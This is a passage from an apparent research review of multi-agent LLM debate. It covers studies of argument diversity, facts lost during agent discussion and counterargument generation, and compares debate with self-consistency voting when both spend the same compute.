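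Another model extracted each essay's main argument and judged how much it overlapped with the others in the same debate. In a check on 100 pairs of arguments, the model agreed with each of two human annotators 93% of the time on whether the two arguments were substantially the same.

An argument counts as unique if no other essay in its group makes substantially the same one. Since a larger group offers more chances of a match, Kim and colleagues calculate the rate for samples of equal size. Suppose a group has $N$ arguments, and $d$ of the others match a given one. The chance that a sample of $m$ arguments, including that one, contains none of its matches is

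$$u=\binom{N-1-d}{m-1}\Big/\binom{N-1}{m-1}$$

The group's rate is the average of $u$ over all its arguments. For main arguments, $m$ is at most five. For example, two of the nine writers in a debate might make the same argument. If a sample of five includes one of them, the chance that the remaining four don't include the other is 35/70, so each of their arguments counts as half unique.

When the models saw only the question, just 3.4% of their main arguments were unique within a debate, compared with 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping essential hygiene and giving up the anxious pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said something similar. Others wrote about the advertising that created the obsession, hand washing as a way to save lives, or religious purification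 as a search for the sacred.

The 3.4% figure may somewhat overstate the sameness. Kim and colleagues sampled several answers from each model and reduced them to one representative argument, which would exclude an unusual answer that a model gave only once. But they counted every human writer separately.

They then asked each model for a whole set of essays at once, with instructions to vary the central claims as widely as possible. The share of unique arguments rose to 45% for GPT and 82% for Gemini, which is above the human rate. Even so, a single model covered between 50% (Claude) and 55% (Gemini) of a reference list made by grouping the human arguments into clusters. Only 48 to 60% of a model's varied arguments matched anything a human writer had argued, so much of the new variety lay outside that list.

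Pooling all five models raised coverage to 73.9%. Together they found 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. They tended to miss narrow arguments and specific proposals, and many useful objections are of this kind. For example, a resident of the invented town would know about the primary school on the ring road, but a model could raise it only if the prompt mentioned it.

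The models' supporting points were also more alike than people's. In 16 debates where several people and all five models had made the same main argument, 41.0% of the human supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. When Kim and colleagues gave a model the main argument, biography and tone of one human contributor at a time, its share of unique points rose to only 18.4% on average. People more often cited a particular case, such as Hurricane Sandy, while models relied on general principles and unnamed research.

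The same pattern appeared in 61 forums from the magazine *Boston Review*, whose essays are about three times as long. In these forums, 78.6% of human main arguments were unique, compared with 18.4% of the models'. The five models with varied prompts together covered 63.1% of the human clusters.

These results don't show that the missing arguments were good, because Kim and colleagues measured the variety of arguments, not their quality. The human list is also incomplete because it draws on about five essays per debate, so some of the unmatched model arguments may be sound points that no invited writer made.

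These experiments tested single prompts and pooling rather than debate, and no model read or replied to another's essay. In a peer-revision debate among copies of one model, the agents would start with the kind of answers that converged here, so they may have no different arguments to pass on. Using models from several companies may help less than hoped, because 3.4% is already the rate across five companies' models.

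Assigning opposite sides guarantees disagreement, but it may not widen the range of arguments much. On yes-or-no questions, asking models for variety lowered the share of their essays in favour from 56.1% to 49.6%, almost identical to the human share of 49.7%. Yet across all the debates, a typical model given the same instructions still missed about half of the human arguments.

If a model judges a debate by picking the best essay, it may discard the rare objection that the debate was supposed to find. Kim and colleagues had six automated evaluators compare essays with common arguments against essays with unique ones, and all six leaned towards the common arguments. When people had written the essays, the evaluators preferred the common arguments in 59 to 75% of debates, although the lowest figure was not statistically significant.

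### Debate compared with a single writer

There is little direct evidence on whether debate finds more objections. Most researchers who compared debate with a single writer on open-ended questions measured variety, balance or quality, and did not count how many objections from a list were raised.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this directly, in *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, write argumentative essays by several methods. In the simplest, one model wrote one essay. In another, five agents wrote independently and a judge, using the same model, chose the best draft. In the standard debate, the agents also read one another's drafts and revised twice before the judge chose. Another version gave each agent a persona with its own field of expertise.

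Nguyen and colleagues also designed their own method, Creative-MAD. It gives each agent a lasting way of thinking, such as logical analysis or emotional reasoning, and shows the agent only the two drafts least like its own.

They ran every method 15 times per question, and a much larger model scored the essays for quality. They measured diversity by comparing the final essays from five separate runs, on a scale from 1 (all five identical) to 5 (nothing in common).

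| Method | Quality, Qwen | Quality, Gemma | Diversity, Qwen | Diversity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one essay | 73.7 | 82.1 | 1.52 | 1.71 |
| Five independent drafts | 74.2 | 82.4 | 1.54 | 1.72 |
| Standard debate | 80.6 | 84.9 | 1.47 | 1.68 |
| Debate with personas | 82.3 | 85.0 | 1.67 | 1.75 |
| Creative-MAD | 82.8 | 85.1 | 2.24 | 1.92 |

Nguyen and colleagues found that debate produced better essays than a single writer did, but slightly less varied ones. The loss of variety in essays was only about as large as the variation between repeated measurements, but variety fell with both models in all four kinds of writing they tested, including scientific ideas and practical problem-solving. Choosing among independent drafts had little effect on variety, so they attribute the loss to the agents reading one another's work.

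The diversity score measures how much the results of separate runs differ, not how many counterarguments each essay contains. One debate could produce an essay full of objections even if the next run would produce the same ones. The gain in quality might come partly from better treatment of the other side, but nobody counted the counterarguments.

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of the field, describes personas as the main way that debate systems introduce different perspectives, yet 53.6% of the designs it covers give agents no persona. In *Debate-to-Write*, Hu, Chan and colleagues (2025) had agents with personas debate before writing an argumentative essay, and report more diverse and persuasive arguments in both automatic and human evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues note that this system draws new personas for every run, so some of the variety may come from the choice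 of personas rather than the debate.

Giving agents different documents has a clearer effect. In *MoDS*, Balepur, Siu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4 to summarise about ten documents that disagreed over a yes-or-no question, such as whether law school is worth it. Each document has its own speaker, a model instance that answers from that document alone. A moderator, also a model, picks speakers for each topic and asks each one a tailored question. The model then writes the summary from an outline of the points for and against.

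Coverage here means the share of the documents that a summary cites. All the methods wrote about three sentences per topic, which removes the advantage of length. These are the results for 183 questions drawn from the website Debatepedia, with three topics per summary:

| Method | Documents cited in the whole summary | Documents cited in an average paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| All documents in one prompt | 58.8% | 28.0% |
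| Separate summaries, then merged | 78.7% | 36.4% |
| Speakers and a moderator | 87.2% | 60.7% |

Across the whole summary, most of the gain came from reading the documents one at a time, which needs no discussion. The panel's advantage was much larger within paragraphs, probably because the moderator went back to the speakers on each topic. Readers also rated the panel's summaries as more balanced, at 4.03 out of 5 compared with 3.55 for the single prompt. But the speakers never rebut one another, so the experiment supports using separate advocates for separate material and provides little evidence about the value of argument between them. Documents are also a coarse unit, since a single document may make several objections, or the same one as another document.

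### Objections that disappear during a discussion

Agents can also lose considerations they started with. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, split the background of 1,754 disputed moral and news issues into short factual statements. They marked a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone interprets or judges the issue. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no, then discussed the issue with the others for three rounds. After each round, a model checked which facts still appeared in what the agents wrote.

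Before the discussion, the agents together stated nearly all the critical facts. By the end, 22 to 72% of those facts no longer appeared in any agent's response, depending on the model, the kind of issue and whose responses each agent could read. GPT-4.1 agents discussing news issues lost 67.8% of the facts when every agent read all the others' responses. When GPT-4.1 agents went through three rounds without seeing one another's responses, they lost 19.2%. Interaction therefore explains most of the loss, though repeated rewriting explains some of it.

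The facts that remained were more abstract than those that were lost. In a debate about the town centre, "some residents need vehicle access" would probably last longer than the detail that certain disabled residents can't walk from the car park to the pharmacy. The general statement is much less useful for designing an exemption, even though it sounds like the same objection.

Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but hardly helped them retain facts. On news issues, a mixture of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 retained 59.8% of the critical facts, while a mixture of three GPT models retained 35.7%. Most of this advantage may come from including models that lose fewer facts, rather than from mixing companies. When every agent used the same model and could read all the others, GPT-4.1 retained 32%, Gemini 3 retained 65% and Qwen 3.5 retained 72%. The mixed group did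 only a little better than their average of 56%.

A fact counts as lost in this study if it is missing from the agents' latest responses. It may still be in the transcript, so a judge who reads more than the final answers could find it. Wan, Wu and colleagues suggest that agents keep a shared record of the evidence. Such a record would also help with objections, because an agent could mark each one as answered or still open.

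### Finding a strong objection

An objection also has to be worth answering. Experienced debaters often attack a premise that the other side relies on but has not stated. For example, the argument that schools should abolish homework because it takes up free time assumes that free time is more productive than homework. Ozaki, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DEBATE OPPONENT*, turned this strategy into three steps: list the premises, choose one to attack, and write the counterargument. They tested it on 100 debate topics with three models, using either a separate prompt for each step or one prompt for all three.

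GPT-4o judged the results after being compared with human debate experts on a smaller sample. The single prompt won 65% of the comparisons on overall strength, 61% on attacking a more critical premise and 73% on attacking a more implicit one. The two approaches were level on overall strength in the simplest variant, which did not define what makes a premise critical. A plain request for a counterargument ranked above every multi-step version but below the best single prompt with all three steps.

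Ozaki and colleagues offer several explanations. If a model invents a premise in the first step, the later steps build on it. Choosing a premise to attack is also hard. In an earlier test, experts endorsed only 79% of the premises GPT-4 had picked as good targets. Every method in the comparison used a single model with no opponent, so the results aren't evidence against debate. They do suggest that designers should test whether breaking the objector's task into many small prompts helps before using that approach in a debate system.

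Entrants in a related 2025 competition had to generate critical questions that challenge weak or vague claims in an argument. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, which did not use debate. One small model proposed many questions and another selected the most relevant.

There is some evidence that debate helps models recover unstated premises. In *Multi-Agent LLM Debate Unveils the Premise Left Unsaid*, Ku, Shin and colleagues (2025) had two agents evaluate competing premises over several rounds and concluded that the interaction was valuable. But performance fell when they forced the agents to defend assigned positions, because the agents stuck to flawed reasoning. An agent assigned a side will produce objections even when it has no good ones.

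### When an objection changes the conclusion

Qian followed objections further than most researchers, by recording what the agents said about each other's arguments and what happened to their answers. Qian used 50 opinion questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. Two or three agents first answered independently and then replied to one another. The agents all used the same model, different models from one family, or models from different developers. Each turn included a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile instruction to stress-test every position, or no instruction about tone.

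Agents reported far more agreement when given friendly instructions than hostile ones. Even without an instruction about tone, they strongly agreed in 64.7 to 92.4% of replies. In two-agent debates between copies of the same model, hostile instructions led mainly to qualified agreement, and only 12.0% of replies leaned towards disagreement. That share was 43.7% when the models came from different developers.

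The agents labeled their own replies fairly accurately. A judge from another model family, which could not see the agents' labels or the tone instructions, chose the same label in 82 to 92% of cases. So the hostile instructions did increase disagreement in the replies themselves.

The answers hardly changed, either over a whole debate or from one turn to the next. In two-agent debates, agents switched options in 4 to 5% of turns. But they often switched when the other agent had pushed back and they then strongly agreed with it. In those cases, all agents switched if both models came from the same family and 55% did if the models came from different developers, though each figure is based on 20 cases or fewer.

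Qian also looked for smaller effects in the probabilities that two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, assigned to possible responses. In one test, a model rated its own earlier position from 1 to 7 after reading either the other agent's argument or neutral filler text. When both agents leaned towards disagreement, Qwen's average rating was 6.74 after filler and 5.81 after an argument, while Inkling's barely changed. Both models kept assigning a high probability to the option they already held. At least for Qwen, an objection could weaken the model's support for its reasons without changing its conclusion.

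To test whether stronger opposition would have more effect, Qian privately told one agent to oppose the message it was answering. The share of the other agent's replies that leaned towards disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but the share of agents that changed their option rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%.

An agent may also keep its answer because it had already considered the objection. In one case where an agent did switch, the other had pointed out how people would ordinarily read the survey question, a point missing from the first agent's reasoning. Qian suspects that agents rarely raise points the others have missed when they all start from the same prompt and knowledge, and suggests giving them different information or tools. This fits the result with separate document speakers, though neither experiment tests the idea directly.

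Fixed answer options can also hide a useful change. In the town-centre debate, a survey would record "yes" both before and after the switch to a trial. Qian partly allowed for this by having a model compare the agents' written positions, and the model found a new conclusion in at most 6.4% of the sampled cases. But the model checked only whether the main conclusion had changed, so it could reasonably have treated a new condition or exemption as no change.

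## Is debate more accurate than chain of thought when both spend the same compute?

When a question has a right answer, debate is often more accurate than a single chain of thought, but it also uses more compute. Three agents that debate for three rounds call the model nine times, while a chain of thought calls it once. Self-consistency, which takes a vote over several chains, also improves accuracy with extra calls, but the chains don't exchange arguments. To measure what the exchange adds, researchers need to give the single-agent method as much compute as the debate. In most such comparisons so far, debate has been no more accurate than a vote. The main exception used a larger model than most and counted reading text as using little compute.

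### Samples, tokens and the exchange

A debate differs from one chain of thought in three ways: it makes several attempts at the question, it processes more text, and its agents read one another's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, separates these effects by adding two votes to the comparison. Let $p_1$ be the accuracy of one chain, $p_D$ the accuracy of the debate, and $V(m)$ the accuracy of a majority vote over $m$ independent chains. If the debate has $K$ agents and costs as much as $k$ chains, then

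$$p_D-p_1=[V(K)-p_1]+[V(k)-V(K)]+[p_D-V(k)]$$

The first bracket is the gain from making one attempt per agent, the second is the gain from using the rest of the debate's compute for more attempts, and the last is the gain or loss from the exchange between agents. Suppose one chain gets 60% of questions right, a vote over three chains gets 65%, a vote over 16 gets 69%, and a debate among three agents that uses as much compute as 16 chains gets 68%. The debate beats the single chain by eight points, but the exchange makes it one point less accurate than a vote that uses the same compute.

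To find $k$, let one chain use $c$ tokens of prompt and $\ell$ tokens of response. With $K$ agents and $T$ rounds, the debate makes $KT$ calls that each cost at least this much. From round two onwards, every agent also reads the latest response of each of the other $K-1$ agents, which adds $(T-1)K(K-1)\ell$ tokens in total. Dividing the debate's tokens by those of one chain gives

$$k=KT+(T-1)K(K-1)\,r,\qquad r=\frac{\ell}{c+\ell}$$

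where $r$ is the response's share of a chain's tokens. For three agents, three rounds and $r=0.6$, this comes to $9+2\cdot3\cdot2\cdot0.6=16.2$ chains. A nine-sample vote therefore matches this debate in calls, but has only a little over half as many tokens. Five agents debating for three rounds would use as many tokens as 39 chains, because the amount of reading grows roughly with the square of the number of agents.

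Debate and voting can sometimes be compared even when they use different amounts of compute. If a vote uses less compute than a debate and is at least as accurate, the exchange between debaters wasn't worth the extra compute. To show that the exchange helps, a debate has to beat a vote that uses at least as much compute. Researchers often use a vote that takes less, so a tie counts against debate and a narrow win is only weak evidence that the exchange helps.

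For open-ended questions, where a vote isn't possible, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends a control that instead collects independent responses and uses one more call to combine them all into a final answer. For the car-free town centre, that would mean comparing the debate with a dozen or so separate rationales merged in a single call.

Copies of one model may not gain much from debating each other. If they all have the same prompt and no outside tools, their messages can't add information about the answer that the prompt lacked. Formally, $I(Y;H\mid X)=0$, where $Y$ is the answer, $H$ the transcript of the debate and $X$ the shared prompt. But a model often fails to work out everything its prompt implies. Debating and taking more samples are both ways to spend more computation on the prompt, and only experiments can show which works better.

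### Debate against a vote

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) isolated the effect of debate from that of voting. Five copies of a model answered each question independently and then debated. The researchers compared a vote on the first answers with a vote on the answers after debate. They tested two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on seven benchmarks, for a total of 14 model-benchmark pairs.

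Averaged over the 14 pairs, a single run scored 67.0%, a debate with two rounds of exchange scored 71.5%, and the vote scored 74.7%. Comparing the debate only with the single run would suggest that debating added 4.5 points, but voting without any debate scored about three points higher than the debate.

The gap between the vote and the debate varied sharply by subject. On the four pairs that involve arithmetic or grade-school word problems, the vote beat the debate by an average of 10.8 points. On the other ten, which cover medicine, formal logic, common sense and judgements about chatbot responses, the two were within a tenth of a point of each other. Over half of the vote's total lead comes from Qwen's arithmetic, where the debate scored 76.0%, below both a single run (81.4%) and the vote (99.0%). The debate also used several times as much compute as the vote, so it was less efficient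 even where the two were equally accurate.

Longer debates didn't help. Qwen's average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds of exchange to 70.5% after five, and Llama's fell from 69.3% to 67.6%. Choi and colleagues also prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, an exchange doesn't change the agents' expected belief in the right answer.

A better debate design might be more accurate with the same compute. In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five published designs, including Du and colleagues' peer-revision debate and Liang and colleagues' debate with a negative agent and a judge. They ran each design with four models, among them GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B, on nine benchmarks of knowledge, maths and programming. The debates used about six model calls per question.

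None of the five debate designs significantly beat a single chain of thought in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark, and the design with a negative agent did not do so in any. With GPT-4o-mini, self-consistency scored higher than every debate design on five of the seven benchmarks where a vote was possible. Adding agents or rounds seldom changed the outcome.

Part of this deficit comes from the prompts. Zhang and colleagues told the chain-of-thought model to think step by step, but did not give this instruction to the agents in Du and colleagues' debate design. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% when it answered directly, 74.7% in that debate and 80.7% with chain of thought. When Zhang and colleagues added the instruction to two of the debate designs, it consistently improved them.

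Zhang and colleagues had more success with debate when they mixed models. In one test, each reply came at random from either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B. The design from Du and colleagues then averaged 76.7% over the nine benchmarks, compared with 74.3% when GPT-4o-mini debated itself and 69.9% when Llama did. But GPT-4o-mini averaged 77.0% on the same benchmarks with a single chain of thought, so a user could have done just as well by using it without debate. Zhang and colleagues compared the mixed debate with the average of the two models' chain-of-thought scores, which is easier to beat, and not with a vote over the same mixture.

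Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, did make that comparison, as part of the broadest test of debate against voting so far. They used 23 open models, with between 0.6 billion and 109 billion parameters, including several released in 2026. In the basic test, three copies of a model debated for three rounds, and the control was a vote over nine independent samples. These are the average scores, in per cent:

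| Task | One agent | Debate | Nine samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Biographies | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 |

Debate clearly beat one agent on three of the four tasks with countable answers, and had no room to improve on the fourth, arithmetic. Debate and the vote were statistically level on three of these tasks, and the vote won on CommonsenseQA. Biographies were scored by the share of checkable claims that other models judged correct. Since biographies can't be put to a vote, the researchers pooled the claims from nine written independently. These claims were more accurate than the ones in biographies that agents wrote after reading one another's.

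The debate and the nine samples used the same number of calls and almost the same number of written tokens, but the debate used 3.4 times as many tokens overall, equivalent to about 31 samples. The formula above gives at most 21 for a debate of this shape, even if $r$ were 1, because it assumes that agents read only the previous round. In these debates, the agents had to reprocess a growing transcript each time. The debate therefore tied with a vote that used less than a third as many tokens.

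Debate between different models was slightly less accurate than a vote among them. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a vote over nine samples from the same three models. Debate scored 88.4% on average and the vote 89.4%, a gap of 1.04 points with a 95% confidence interval from 0.52 to 1.61. Combining several small models often beat the best of them by a wide margin, but voting alone accounted for all of that gain. When debate did help, most of the benefit came from the first exchange. In a separate test with ten mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% between the first and second rounds, then stayed flat through the fifth.

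Both of these votes used fewer tokens than the debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran a smaller experiment that measured tokens directly. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated for three rounds on 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The debate averaged 19,571 tokens per question, enough for about 22 independent chains, and got 56.7% right. A vote over 16 chains got 58.1% right with 13,982 tokens. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of the vote to 3.5 in favour of debate, so the experiment rules out a large advantage for debate but not a small one.

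The experiment also included a placebo debate, in which the agents received messages about unrelated questions instead of one another's answers. The placebo scored 55.0%, 1.7 points below the real debate, so the content of the messages seems to have made little difference on this benchmark.

Another part of the experiment gave each of the five agents only some of the evidence about four candidates, and the evidence they all shared pointed to the wrong one. Debate picked the right candidate in 18.2% of cases, compared with 1.0% for a vote over 30 samples that used about the same compute. Both did worse than random guessing, which would have been right 25% of the time. A single call that saw all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, compared with the debate's 23,604. All five agents mentioned all of their private evidence in just 6% of cases. Dividing the evidence worked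 much better for Balepur and colleagues, who used GPT-4 and a moderator.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalysed the published tables of nine studies of debate and other multi-agent systems to see how much the choice of baseline matters. The tables include 318 comparisons of a system with both a single pass and a baseline that combined several samples. The system beat the single pass in 123 of them, but in 53 of those 123 it did not beat the baseline with several samples. Most of those 53 leads over the single pass were small enough to have arisen by chance, and only about 15 were statistically clear.

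Across all comparisons with a sampled or resource-matched baseline, the multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average. The gap was only 1.2 points where the original researchers had matched a specific resource, but this figure comes from two studies. The audit overlaps with the other evidence because its nine studies include those of Choi and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. Six of the nine also set out to scrutinise multi-agent systems, so 53 out of 123 is not an estimate for the whole literature.

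### A small win for debate

One of the nine studies favoured debate. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, varying the numbers of samples, agents and rounds up to about 20 times the compute of one chain of thought. A single chain scored 64.3%. At best, self-consistency scored 68.7%, with ten samples, and debate scored 70.0%, with four agents and two rounds. A mixture of agents, in which several model instances write drafts and later instances merge them, reached 71.4%.

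Self-consistency stopped improving at around ten samples, so a larger budget would not obviously have helped it catch up. A vote levels off because chains from one model tend to make the same mistakes. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, use a standard formula for this. If the errors of any two chains have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ chains are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\rho(n-1)}$$

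independent ones. With a correlation of 0.25, ten chains are worth 3.1 independent votes and 20 are worth 3.5, and no number of chains is worth more than four. An exchange might get past this limit, because it can change the answers instead of just counting them. But in the experiment by Wunderlich and colleagues, debate levelled off too, at around four agents.

The 1.3-point advantage is 13 questions out of 1,000, and each score has a margin of error of about three points. A paired test would have been more sensitive, since all the methods answered the same questions, but Wunderlich and colleagues rely on the pattern being consistent across settings. They also compare the best setting of each method, which gives debate more chances of a lucky high score because it has two numbers to vary and self-consistency has only one.

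The way they counted compute helped debate as well. They estimated how long each method would run on eight graphics processors. A model can read a whole prompt in one pass, but it has to fetch its weights from memory again for every token it writes. With their formulas and hardware, reading a token takes the 70B model about 14 microseconds and writing one takes about 176, so a token read costs only 8% as much as a token written. Other researchers draw the line elsewhere. Li and colleagues, for instance, count only the tokens that the agents write. The choice makes a large difference to how many chains the vote gets. For three agents, three rounds and responses that make up 60% of a chain's tokens, the matching number is:

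| What counts as cost | Chains that match the debate |
|---|---|
| Model calls, or tokens written | 9 |
| Estimated run time | 9.9 |
| All tokens, with agents reading only the previous round | 16.2 |
| All tokens, with agents rereading every earlier round | 25.2 |

Run time is a reasonable measure of compute for someone who owns the hardware, but total tokens are a better measure for a customer who pays the same price for each one. The best debate that Wunderlich and colleagues found used four agents and two rounds. Matching its run time allows a vote over about nine chains, while matching its total tokens allows about 15. Self-consistency had levelled off by ten chains, so the extra chains might not have closed the gap. The choice of measure makes their result less general, but probably doesn't account for it.

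The amount of room that agents have to think may explain more. Nguyen, Gupta and Le studied debates in which reading and writing share a fixed window of $W$ tokens. If the question takes $q$ tokens, each message from another agent takes $m$ and fixed instructions take $h$, then an agent in a group of $n$ has

$$g=W-q-(n-1)m-h$$

tokens left for its own reasoning. Suppose the window is 2,000 tokens, the question takes 200, the instructions take 50 and each message takes 300. An agent in a group of three has 1,150 tokens left, and an agent in a group of six has 250. A chain in a vote reads no messages, so it has 1,750 however many others there are.

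Losing some room does little harm until a solution no longer fits. Nguyen, Gupta and Le found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, which they model as

$$p(g)=p_{\max}\frac{g^{\kappa}}{g^{\kappa}+g_0^{\kappa}}$$

Here $p_{\max}$ is the model's accuracy with no token limit, $g_0$ is the number of tokens within which half the solutions fit, and $\kappa$ sets how steep the curve is. With $g_0=300$ and $\kappa=4$, an agent with 1,150 tokens reaches over 99% of its full accuracy, and an agent with 250 reaches about a third. Adding agents to a debate can therefore make each one less accurate, because they share the same token budget.

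One study tested five open models on four reasoning tasks, comparing each debate with a self-consistency vote that had the same context window and number of agents. Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings, and debate was significantly ahead in only 0.5%. The gap was widest in small windows and almost disappeared in the largest. Wunderlich and colleagues gave each agent its own context, so agents didn't have to cut their reasoning to make room for messages. They found that debate and voting had similar accuracy, as we should expect under those conditions.

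Model size may matter too. On the same benchmark, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that a mixture of agents built from Llama 3.1 8B scored 7.2 points lower than self-consistency with equal tokens, while one built from the 70B version beat self-consistency by 2.7 points. A larger model may be better at merging conflicting drafts. But Wunderlich and colleagues also tested the 8B version and found that some mixtures were among the most efficient settings for that model, so size probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

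In their 8B runs, no method scored above 53% on MMLU-Pro, and the largest set-ups cost more than a single chain from the 70B model, which scored 64.3%. Someone with money for a debate among small models may do better to buy one answer from a larger model.

### Debating only when in doubt

Extra compute also helps little on questions the model usually gets right already. Wunderlich and colleagues sorted their questions by how often a single chain solved them. Averaged over all their methods, spending 15 to 20 times as much compute raised accuracy by 2.2 points on easy questions and 9.0 points on hard ones. In selective debate, the model first answers using little compute, and a debate follows only if there are signs of doubt.

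The saving is easy to calculate. If a first answer costs $C_1$, a debate costs a further $C_2$ and a share $u$ of questions go to debate, the average cost is

$$C_1+u\,C_2$$

If a debate adds four times the compute of the first answer, debating every question uses five times as much compute as answering once, while debating one question in ten uses 1.4 times as much. Whether debating fewer questions preserves accuracy depends on picking the right ones to debate.

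*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026) tested how well a simple signal can pick out the questions where debate helps. The study ran Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 8B on 300 questions from MuSiQue, which require combining facts from several passages. It compared a single answer, a vote over three samples, and a debate between two agents with a moderator, each limited to 960 generated tokens per question.

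That limit made the comparison fairer than most, but the compute still wasn't equal. With Llama, the vote generated a median of 26 tokens and the debate 518. The debate also read the passages seven times instead of three, so it used about 2.4 times as much compute as the vote.

The best method depended on the model. Llama scored 39.7% with a single answer, 40.3% with the vote and 43.7% with debate. Ministral did best with the vote, at 49.0%, and worst with debate, at 47.0%. Choosing a correct answer whenever at least one method produced it would have given Llama 57.7%, 14 points more than using debate for every question. Some of that gain is luck, since picking the best of three runs of the same method would also raise the score, but it suggests that the methods get different questions right.

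The signal was disagreement among the three samples. For Llama, debate had these effects on the vote's answers:

| The three samples | Questions | Debate corrected the vote | Debate spoiled a correct vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 127 | 17 | 18 |
| Two agreed | 99 | 14 | 17 |
| All differed | 74 | 16 | 2 |

When all three samples differed, debate corrected eight answers for every one it made wrong. In the other two groups, it made slightly more answers wrong than it corrected. Debating only the 74 questions in the last row raised accuracy to 45.0%, 1.3 points higher than debating all 300. The same rule gave Ministral 50.7%, 1.7 points higher than its best fixed method. Neither gain is statistically significant.

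The rule misses most of the questions that debate could have corrected. In 31 of the 47 cases where debate helped Llama, at least two samples had agreed on the wrong answer, and in 17 of them all three had. No measure of disagreement can separate these cases from the similar number in which the vote was right and debate made the answer wrong. Disagreement shows where debate is unlikely to do harm, but it does not identify questions that the model consistently gets wrong. The three researchers also asked Llama for one reason why its unanimous answer might be wrong, and whether it would change that answer. It changed all 127, including 66 that were correct, so this signal was useless. They note that the wording of the prompt may have caused this.

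A model's confidence in its own answer can instead be used to decide which items to debate. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) describes a system that classifies how the parts of an argument relate to one another. Debating every item didn't improve the results, so the system sent only the least certain 14% to debate. Debate helped a lot where the first model's preferred answer had only a small lead. Where the lead was above 0.8, debate changed 49 classifications, 62% of them for the worse.

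*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) uses confidence to decide how much debate to hold. A leading agent answers first, and the process stops there if the probabilities the model gave to the answer's tokens indicate little doubt. Otherwise, a second agent challenges the answer and the leader revises it. If doubt remains, another agent offers support, and an expert may follow. Only one agent speaks to the leader at a time, so no agent has to read messages from a whole group.

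Yoa and colleagues report accuracy on a par with full multi-agent methods, using about 1.3 times as many tokens as a single agent. They explain this by assuming that a model is wrong more often when it is less confident, which they checked, and that the agents it consults have the right answer often enough. The method doesn't help with confident mistakes, because those never reach the debate. This limits its use for supplying missing objections, since Wan and colleagues found that a strong early belief also makes a rationale more one-sided.

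### Reasoning models and larger models

Neither Wunderlich and colleagues nor Choi and colleagues tested reasoning models. These models already use a lot of compute on one answer and often check it as they go, so debate may help them less. They also make debates harder to run. In the study by Ferreira and colleagues, five models wrote so many thinking tokens per turn that the transcript filled the context window. The agents then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong.

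Giving agents too little room to answer nearly led to a false conclusion. In the affected comparison, debate at first trailed self-consistency by 1.84 points, but the gap shrank to 0.06 points after Ferreira and colleagues reran the failed debates with a larger window. The extra room alone raised Qwen3.5-27B's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 24% to 82%. A report that a reasoning model does badly in debates is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether its agents had enough room to answer.

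With that problem fixed, the results for reasoning models look much like the rest. In the audit of nine studies, multi-agent systems scored below their sampled or matched baselines by 2.8 points with reasoning models and 5.3 points with ordinary ones. The audit also covers a 2026 study by Tran and Kiela, who gave single agents and multi-agent systems the same number of thinking tokens. The multi-agent set-ups scored higher in 32 of 96 comparisons and averaged 0.7 points lower overall. Half of these set-ups were really one agent refining its own work. Without them, the multi-agent average was higher by only 0.2 points.

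Reasoning models may also leave useful reasoning out of what they share with other agents. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave 50 of the divided-evidence puzzles to copies of a 14B model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, 94% of the text they produced was private thinking. The copies solved none of the puzzles, although the same model solved all of them when it saw all the evidence at once. Agents that exchange only short final answers can't check each other's reasoning or consider the objections in it.

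The accuracy results may not carry over to the strongest models of 2026. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models partly because a frontier model gets nearly everything right on these benchmarks, which leaves debate little to improve. The amount of text agents have to read does carry over, because it depends on the number of agents, the number of rounds and the length of the messages, whatever the model.

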